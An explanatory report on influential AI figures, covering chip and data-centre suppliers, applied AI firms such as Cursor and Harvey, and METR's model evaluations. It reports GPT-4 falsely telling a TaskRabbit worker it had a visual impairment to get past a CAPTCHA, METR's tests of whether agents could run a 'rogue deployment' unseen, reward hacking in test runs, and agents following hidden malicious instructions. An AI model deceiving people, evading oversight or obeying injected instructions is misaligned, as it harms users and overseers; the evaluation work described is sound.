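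Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, and Commercial Observer's *Larry Ellison* (2026) calls him AI's "pre-eminent landlord". Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI as part of Stargate, a $500 billion project. It pays for land, power and chips long before OpenAI pays rent, so it has had to borrow. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Oracle had more than $100 billion in debt and a cash flow of minus $24.7 billion.

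Intrator and Payne run younger companies that do little except provide computing for AI. Fortune (2025) calls CoreWeave's business a "neocloud", which competes with established providers such as AWS and Google Cloud. Its customers include nine of the ten leading model providers, according to *Science & Technology Medal*, an award notice that appears to use CoreWeave's own wording. The company raised $1.5 billion when it went public in March 2025, according to NJBIZ's *No. 5* (2026). By December its shares were 52% below their peak.

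Josh Payne, a 32-year-old former coal miner, builds data centers where power is cheap and leases them to AI companies. In *Josh Payne*, Perrigo (2026) describes sites above the Arctic Circle, on the Portuguese coast and beside the Ohio River. His company, Nscale, is barely two years old and worth about $14.6 billion. Payne says its capacity for 2027 is nearly sold out and 2028 is filling up.

### Who pays

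Reuters reported in March that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were expected to spend at least $630 billion on AI infrastructure this year. They can cover much of that with profits from their older businesses. Most other companies need outside money, and suppliers have started to help arrange it. Broadcom is setting up a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, starting with $35 billion for Anthropic's expansion. Nvidia helps Nscale with the upfront costs and liabilities of its data centers, which gets Nvidia's chips running sooner and gives it a wider range of customers.

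Critics call this circular. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave’s CEO sees a ‘violent change’*, presents that charge alongside Intrator's view that a violent change is disrupting the supply chain. If a chip company helps a customer pay for its chips, the sale looks like independent demand but partly depends on the seller's money. If AI revenue disappoints, the seller could lose both the customer and the investment. Intrator has a point too, because Nscale has nearly sold out its capacity for 2027, which suggests that people do want the computing.

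These investments will pay off only if the customers at the end of the chain spend enough. AWS's AI business has passed $25 billion, presumably in annual revenue, which is an eighth of what Amazon is spending on AI infrastructure this year. Buildings and chips earn money for several years, so the gap isn't alarming by itself, but revenue still has to grow a lot. Investors were nervous by late July, when Fortune reported that a chip slump was driving the Nasdaq toward a correction.

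Grady and Lin invest smaller sums, and earlier. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies, expects most of them to fail, and hopes one or two will earn enough to cover the losses. Sequoia was an early investor in Nvidia. More recently it has backed OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence.

### Josh Parker and the use of energy and water

Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, joined the company in August 2023 but had never planned to work there or in sustainability, according to Axios' *Meet the sustainability exec at the center of the AI boom* (2026). His team then had one other person and has since grown fourfold. TIME's *Josh Parker* (2026) describes his job as reducing the company's environmental impact and persuading a skeptical public that AI can be good for the environment.

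Nvidia's report in June showed that its Scope 3 emissions, the indirect ones from suppliers and others along its value chain, had nearly tripled in two years. The company has not released data on the full climate footprint of its products in use, and shareholders have asked it to be more open. This is a serious gap because a GPU draws power around the clock for years.

Parker's main defense is efficiency. He told Investment Reports' *Josh Parker* (2025) that "accelerated computing is sustainable computing", since GPU systems do the same work as traditional servers with far less energy. Nvidia also says that making its B200 systems emits 24% less carbon per unit of AI computing than making the older H100 systems. Total emissions can still rise if output grows enough. If every unit of computing got 24% cleaner to make and emissions still tripled, output must have grown about fourfold. Cheaper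 computing probably also encourages people to use more of it.

If the five gigawatts Anthropic has contracted for at AWS ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or around 1% of American electricity consumption. Nvidia is testing technology that lets data centers reduce their power use when demand peaks, which could ease the strain on the grid without changing annual consumption very much.

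Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water. Nvidia's latest generation of hardware, Rubin, is its first to use only liquid cooling, which removes heat from the chips better than air can. Nvidia expects this to save a lot of cooling energy. The effect on water use depends on how a site releases the heat outside, since cooling towers evaporate a lot of water and dry radiators very little. TIME gives no figure for water use.

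Parker told TIME that the industry needs to better communicate "what the actual impacts are". Nvidia could start by publishing the footprint of its products in use. Parker may be able to make that happen, and perhaps get engineers to save some power, but he doesn't decide how many chips Nvidia sells.

### Do suppliers steer AI?

One view is that suppliers only affect how fast AI develops and what it costs. Tan's company makes chips for Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Anthropic uses them too. Garman rents computers to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither man decides what Claude will refuse to do or when the next ChatGPT comes out. Developers also protect themselves by using several suppliers. AWS is Anthropic's primary training partner, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, but Anthropic has also signed a deal for TPUs. The Information has reported that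 Anthropic is in talks with Samsung about making a chip of its own. A supplier with more than $100 billion of debt is also in a weak position to tell its customers how to behave.

On the other view, suppliers have influence because capacity is scarce. When next year's capacity is nearly gone, whoever allocates the rest helps decide which developers can compete. Chip designers also influence research, because a custom chip makes today's methods cheaper relative to unusual ones. A laboratory working on world models, for example, may have to run them on hardware optimized for language models.

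Suppliers can have political influence as well. *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group* (Lake, 2026) reports that Oracle got a major role in Stargate after Ellison's donation. The order of events does not show that the gift bought anything, and OpenAI needed a company willing to build on that scale. But in March 2026, according to Fortune, Trump chose two suppliers, Ellison and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for his technology advisory council and left out two of the leading developers, Musk and Altman.

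For most of the suppliers on the list, the first view fits the evidence better. None of these deals is known to have included a demand about how a model should behave. But the pace of AI development also matters, especially when Dario Amodei and others are asking for a slowdown. A government that wanted to enforce one would probably start with the chips and data centers.

A supplier has more power when its customers have fewer alternatives, which would make Liang the most powerful person in this group. But he has little choice about how to use that power. He would presumably make more and better chips if he could, but the US and Dutch governments withhold the machines he needs. Grady and Lin have much more freedom to choose what to fund. Sutskever can work on superintelligence without selling anything first because investors such as Sequoia agreed to pay for it.

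## People who put AI to work in particular fields

Many people who use AI at work, such as lawyers and programmers, use a product that one company has built around another company's model. The product's maker chooses the model's tasks, the information sent with each request (such as a client's contracts or a patient's record), and how the answers are checked. For example, a legal product can make the model show the passage of a judgment it relied on, which helps a lawyer quickly catch an invented case. With the same model in an ordinary chat window, the lawyer would have to look up the case.

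Such a company can also change suppliers. It usually accesses a model over the internet and pays per use, so it can send its next request to another developer's model, and customers may hardly notice. A developer that raises its prices or falls behind can lose a lot of business this way.

Eleven of TIME's honorees are influential for putting AI to work in a particular field, or for something close to it. Their fields are software, law, medicine, machines and the human work behind training AI. Most of the figures about them are for sales, users and valuations, which show that people want a product but not how much good it does.

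### Cursor

Michael Truell and three MIT classmates founded Anysphere in 2022. The company makes Cursor, a program for writing software. When Cursor came out in March 2023, it mostly predicted how a programmer would finish a line of code. It now also runs agents that can change code across a whole project.

Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Cursor's crossroads* that 67% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Cursor, and that it produces 150 million lines of business code a day. Both figures come from Cursor, and a few months later Truell put the share of Fortune 500 companies at 60%. That share presumably counts a company whether ten of its programmers have Cursor or all of them do, and the daily total may include code that is useless or wrong.

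Truell is open about that risk. He objects to people calling Cursor a tool for "vibe coding", which usually means accepting what the AI writes without reading it, and warns that software made this way eventually starts to crumble (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds 'shaky foundations'*).

METR ran the best-known independent test of such tools in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, with AI allowed for only some tasks, and most used Cursor. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The models have improved so much since then that the slowdown probably doesn't hold for today's Cursor, but the study is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of the time they save.

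### A customer that its suppliers competed with

Cursor grew by selling access to other companies' models, above all Anthropic's Claude. For a while, Anthropic also depended on Cursor. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026) quotes an employee's estimate that Cursor once accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. A share that large should have given Cursor a lot of power over Anthropic.

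Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic executives had privately told Cursor's leaders that the tool was more of a research effort than a big commercial product, according to a person familiar with the talks. A year later, Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, about half a billion more than Cursor. OpenAI, an early investor in Cursor, also had its own coding tool, Codex.

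Cursor's main problem was the price it paid for AI models. One of its backers complained that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business". Garfinkle explains that Cursor paid retail for models that Anthropic got wholesale. If both companies charge a programmer the same monthly fee, Cursor has to pay Anthropic's price for every request out of that fee, while Anthropic pays only what it costs to run the model. Anthropic can therefore afford to charge less.

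Switching suppliers was little help because the developers with the best coding models also sold coding tools. Cursor's executives had also seen Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was negotiating a sale to OpenAI. On January 5, 2026, Truell called what one employee described as an emergency meeting and told the staff that Cursor had to build its own model.

Cursor had already begun developing its own model, Composer, building it on open-weight models from Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin's company. No supplier could cut off Cursor's access to those models. Cursor says that more than 85% of Composer 2.5, released in May, is its own work. But it lacked the chips to train a leading model by itself.

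Elon Musk's SpaceX had the chips, and in April it and Cursor announced that they would develop Composer together. SpaceX also got the right to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion. If the sale fell through, SpaceX would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion fee and $8.5 billion worth of computing. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) describes the deal as a choice between buying Cursor and paying $10 billion to work with it.

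SpaceX paid in shares and completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Cursor brought in $608 million from then to the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. Truell was already working for Musk when TIME listed him as Cursor's chief executive on August 27.

The day after the sale, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not give it new ones before then. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

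Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. He may have meant it, since Truell claimed that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, as Hart (2026) reports in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*. OpenAI also told programmers how to keep using its models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

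Losing Claude would presumably have been far worse, but Anthropic promised within hours to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have done this partly because SpaceX's computing is valuable to it. If so, Cursor's access to Claude now depends partly on what its owner can offer Anthropic.

The law gave Cursor little protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud providers help a customer who wants to leave, but not one whose provider ends the service. OpenAI reversed the cutoff in early December under a deal with SpaceX, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Cursor is now called Grok Build, and AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) says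 its terminal tool also runs models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers.

Truell helped change how programmers work, and his customers' money paid for a good part of Anthropic's early growth. Cursor also had a record of how programmers use AI-generated code in real projects, which model developers lack. Musk says Grok improved significantly after training on a lot of Cursor's data, so a company that only applied AI also changed a frontier model.

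But Truell could not control the price of his most important supply or be sure of keeping it. He sold Cursor within months of the emergency meeting, though he had told employees he was building it for the long term. A company that applies AI is most exposed when its supplier can sell directly to the same customers. Programmers were the easiest customers for an AI developer to reach, since its own staff are programmers.

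### OpenClaw and Manus

Peter Steinberger avoided some of Truell's problems by giving his product away. In November 2025 he released OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, connect to a model of their choice and instruct by chat message. Nine months later the project had ten members, more than 387,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and 81,000 forks, according to 凤凰网. A star is a kind of bookmark and a fork is a copy that someone can modify, so neither figure shows how many people use OpenClaw.

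No developer can put OpenClaw out of business by charging less, and users can switch to another model if one becomes too expensive. Its weakness is security. An agent that reads a person's email and can also send messages or delete files may follow a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads. A company that runs a commercial service can limit what its agents do, but OpenClaw users mostly have to set those limits themselves, and many aren't security experts.

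Xiao Hong's company, Manus, makes a general-purpose agent that uses other companies' models. Like Cursor, it sold itself to a model developer, in this case Meta, which paid $2 billion to $3 billion at the end of 2025. Manus said at the time that it had created more than 80 million virtual computers for its agents to work on and was earning over $100 million a year. By July, Tencent and other former investors were reportedly discussing buying it back at a similar price.

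### Law and courts

Winston Weinberg's company, Harvey, helps lawyers search documents, draft contracts and do legal research. It has offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since 2025, so it can send each task to whichever model does it best. The State of AI reports that Harvey's valuation passed $11 billion in March, more than double what it was the previous June. All three developers could sell legal tools themselves, but investors evidently don't expect them to take Harvey's customers soon.

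In February 2025 Vals AI, an independent testing company, compared several legal AI products with human lawyers. Harvey scored highest among the products in five of the six tasks it entered, but the lawyers were better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract). The test measured accuracy on set tasks, using models that are now old. It did not measure whether clients got cheaper or better advice.

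Any such product can invent a case or misread a real one. Courts have fined lawyers who filed made-up citations from AI tools, and the lawyer is responsible whichever product made the mistake. A firm therefore has to pay someone to check the work, which reduces the savings.

Utkarsh Saxena's Adalat AI turns courtroom speech into a written record. In many Indian courts, a judge or clerk still takes down testimony by hand, which slows hearings. The High Court of Kerala, a state of about 35 million people, ordered its trial courts to use the system for witness testimony from November 2025.

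Kerala's judges also forbade courts to use AI to reach a decision. But an error in a transcript can affect a verdict too, especially if nobody notices it before an appeal, so the witness and the judge still need to read the record. Nobody independent seems to have measured how much time Adalat AI saves or how often it transcribes speech incorrectly. Such a study would be fairly easy, since the courts could compare similar hearings with and without it.

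### Medicine

OpenEvidence, Daniel Nadler's company, answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment and cites the medical research behind each answer. In 2025 it said that more than 40% of American physicians used it every day. If that is even roughly right, the journals it searches and the studies it puts first affect many treatments.

The service is free to American doctors and earns money from advertising. The worry is that drug companies pay to reach doctors while they are choosing a drug. The advertisements may not bias the answers, but doctors have no easy way to check. As with Adalat AI, there seems to be no independent evidence on the most important outcome, whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

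Suchi Saria's Bayesian Health has better evidence. Its software checks hospital records for signs that a patient is getting worse, and its best-studied use is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Roy Adams, Saria and colleagues studied five hospitals where the system monitored about 590,000 patients. Among the sepsis patients it flagged before treatment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours.

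The effect is large, but the study did not assign patients to groups at random. Staff who respond quickly to an alert may give better care in other ways, and the study's statistical adjustments could miss this. Saria also has a financial interest in the result. Even so, the study measured deaths, which is much more useful than a count of users.

### Cars, robots and drones

Companies that put AI into machines are in a stronger position than Cursor was, because a developer cannot easily copy a car factory. Stella Li is executive vice president of the Chinese carmaker BYD, whose driver-assistance system learned from the 3.15 million vehicles equipped with it. 凤凰网 reports that BYD now processes more than 200 million kilometers of driving data a day, or about 63 kilometers per car, which is a plausible daily distance. BYD gets this data from cars it has already sold, while a software company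 would have to persuade a carmaker to share it.

Distance driven measures the amount of data, though, and does not show that the cars are safe. To judge safety, researchers would need to compare BYD's crash rates with the system on and off, on similar roads and in similar weather, because people tend to use driver assistance where driving is easy.

Deng Taihua's AgiBot sold 5,100 robots last year and released GO-2, its own foundation model for robots, in April. He told TIME he wants reliable, reusable robots for factories, warehouses, shops and hotels. The sales figure does not show how many of the robots do paid work every day and how many are in laboratories or showrooms. A better measure would be how many hours a robot works before a person has to step in.

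Valerii Borovyk's company, First Contact, makes drones in Ukraine. When jamming cuts the radio link between an attack drone and its pilot, AI software on board can keep the drone flying toward its target, but nobody can call it back while the link is down. Outsiders can hardly judge how well the technology works because both armies have reasons to hide or exaggerate the results.

### The people who train the models

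Brendan Foody's Mercor, whose customers are AI developers, recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write difficult questions, example answers and grading rules. A developer can train a model by having it attempt the questions and rewarding the answers that score well. If the rules give points for confident answers but not for admitting doubt, the model will probably learn to sound confident. The professionals who write the rules therefore have some influence over how a model behaves, though few users know these people exist.

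In October 2025, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, and the company said it had more than 30,000 contractors. It is hard to measure how much their work improves a model, because developers rarely publish what they train on.

Many of these contractors are teaching AI to do parts of their own jobs. They are paid by the hour, while developers can keep using the results for years. Mercor depends on a few very large customers, any of which could hire its own experts or find ways to train AI with fewer people. Developers already train with fewer people in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

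## Beth Barnes and the testing of AI models

Beth Barnes is the founder and chief executive of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Much of the evidence about AI models comes from the companies that make or sell them, but METR runs its own tests and publishes the results. It ran the 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and it makes the best-known chart of AI's progress.

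### Barnes in 2024 and 2026

According to METR's short biography *Beth Barnes*, Barnes used to work with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which forecast how much AI models will improve as they grow. At OpenAI, she helped develop safety targets. She also tested ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't easily check, and looked for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in programming models before their release.

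Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start what became METR. In TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2024), she explains that she wanted to talk directly to policymakers and other labs, "without having the lab's comms people having strong opinions".

That profile comes from TIME's 2024 list. The same reporter, Harry Booth, wrote her 2026 entry. The 2024 profile opens with an experiment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a visual impairment. The model could not get far alone, and researchers had to give it a hint about how to get past the puzzle.

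In 2024, Booth also credited Barnes with helping Anthropic develop its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development at certain thresholds until it had the matching tests and safeguards. Other developers then adopted similar policies.

TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026) is mostly about METR's work inside AI companies and its chart, which Booth calls a kind of Moore's Law for AI. In March, METR asked leading developers for nonpublic information and placed a staff member at Anthropic to find out whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that current models might already manage a small or temporary one. The Hugging Face attack followed soon after, and OpenAI brought METR in to help investigate it.

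The dangers Barnes talked about in 2024 mostly lay in the future. Two years later she told TIME that models are "getting increasingly close to being able to do some amount of damage". The 2026 profile does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, though it may be her most direct influence on how a developer behaves.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four main steps of the procedure.

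1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear definition of success that a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, METR multiplies the times and takes the square root, which gives 3 hours.
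3. It connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work in many steps, and runs it six times on each task. Staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without really doing the task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is:

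p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of k.

Suppose a made-up model attempts 40 tasks, ten of each length, six times each.

| Time a person needs | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
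| 1 hour | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 60 | 12 | 20% |

With k = 1, the formula implies that h equals successes divided by failures, times the task's length. In the first row, 48 successes divided by 12 failures is 4, and 4 times 1 hour is 4 hours. In the last row, 12 successes divided by 48 failures is a quarter, and a quarter of 16 hours is also 4 hours. The middle rows give the same answer. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore 4 hours, even though none of the tasks took a person 4 hours. Its 80% time horizon is 1 hour. Real results never fit the formula exactly, so METR uses the curve that fits them best.

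A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, although it is often misread as how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among 4-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

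### From an hour to a working week

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models of the time completed nearly all tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and very few that take more than about four hours. METR attributed this to AI agents struggling more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. If that is right, the length of a task is a sensible measure of its difficulty.

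The models soon became too capable for the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new figures generally lay within the error ranges of the old ones (METR, 2026).

That solved the problem only briefly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than twice the figure for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says she does not take the specific number literally. In May METR added a warning to its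 chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a larger update on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Barnes contributed to, presents tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research, including new tasks that are much longer and more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information for both figures, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

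Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. In August, TIME projected that AI could complete month-long tasks by 2030. If the estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is right, a horizon of a working month is about two doublings away and would arrive in the middle of 2027.

The models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the proposals. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the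 results.

The likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, works well when a computer can check thousands of attempts at a program or a proof. It is much harder to use when nobody will know for a year whether a research idea was good. Consistent with this explanation, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers.

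This matters for forecasts of AI that builds better AI. A model that can program for a week without help would save researchers a lot of time, but someone would still have to choose a worthwhile project. But philosophical arguments and evaluation design are only two tests of judgment, and a score of "not useful" doesn't distinguish hopeless proposals from ones that nearly worked.

### How far to trust the chart

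The error ranges are wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. Paying several professionals to spend a week on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail, so for some tasks METR relies on an expert's guess of the time needed. Extra runs of the model help little when it always passes or always fails many of the tasks, as GPT-5 did, because six attempts at one of those tasks provide little more evidence than one.

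*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tests how much uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

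If every recorded human time is too short by half, every model's horizon is too short by half, but the ratio between the newest model's horizon and last year's stays the same. The trend would be distorted only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is, because people who give up are often those who would have needed longest. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long, however, because the people it hires don't know the project and a regular employee would be faster. These errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

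Another objection is that not every doubling represents the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between 2023 and 2025, so the chart may overstate their progress in those years.

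The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, Naam finds that the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. The projections are not METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are shaky. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) supports the general point. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to a 50% horizon of three hours, while METR's tasks gave a horizon of about forty hours that same autumn.

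METR accepts most of this. It compares its tasks to work for a new employee or freelancer, and says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when they are scored by automated tests. It also expects horizons to differ enormously between fields, though it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied.

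Critics also ask why METR uses a 50% success rate, when few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which show a very similar trend. METR says that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

Barnes sees no conflict between the chart and the finding that AI slowed programmers down. She thinks people can overhype today's AI and still underestimate the long-term trend, which seems right. The programmers in the 2025 experiment knew their own software well, an advantage that METR's hired professionals lack. The chart is a good guide to how fast AI is improving at well-defined technical tasks, but not to how much of a particular job it can do today.

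### The assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons come from tests that METR can run on any public model. To find out how much AI is speeding up AI research, METR had to work inside a company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, and put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

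METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very unsure of the exact figure and would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

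When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Only the first explanation would make the headline figure less impressive.

METR's access mattered here. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation.

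METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Cotra has worked out what this might mean for researchers. She did not work on the assessment and has not seen the private version. Her argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes roughly like this:

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to more than double their pace for the total to double. If each used to contribute half, methods must now improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds, the figure is 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
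- Better methods come from researchers' labor and from compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labor. Methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times as much labor.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

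Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which is close, though METR's slowdown experiment is a reason not to rely on such self-reports. The second step also depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experimental compute matter equally. The more experimental compute matters, the larger the gain in labor needed for the same acceleration.

### A threshold and a disagreement

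The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up in its research, but less than twofold, and gave little indication of how close the figure was to two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

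METR published its verdict on the August report together with the assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early warning threshold by then.

An earlier disagreement arose in May, when METR reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

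Five days after METR published its November findings, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic had written shortly before that it might meet the threshold imminently, so the filing doesn't show that METR changed anyone's mind. But a company that tells investors about a threshold has good reason to take a public disagreement over it seriously. This is probably as much power as an evaluator has at present. Barnes helped design a policy that ties a company's duties to measurements, and METR can now say publicly when it reads them differently.

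### Working by permission

METR cannot stop a release, and it sees unreleased models and internal data only if a developer agrees. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and all five have given it access and free use of models. A company that disliked the results could choose not to invite METR back.

The terms of the Anthropic assessment let the company remove any nonpublic information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

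That reason has some merit. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want the fastest company's methods made public. Anthropic could also have refused the whole investigation, as any developer still can. METR kept the right to say that evidence was missing, so readers at least know to be careful with the rest.

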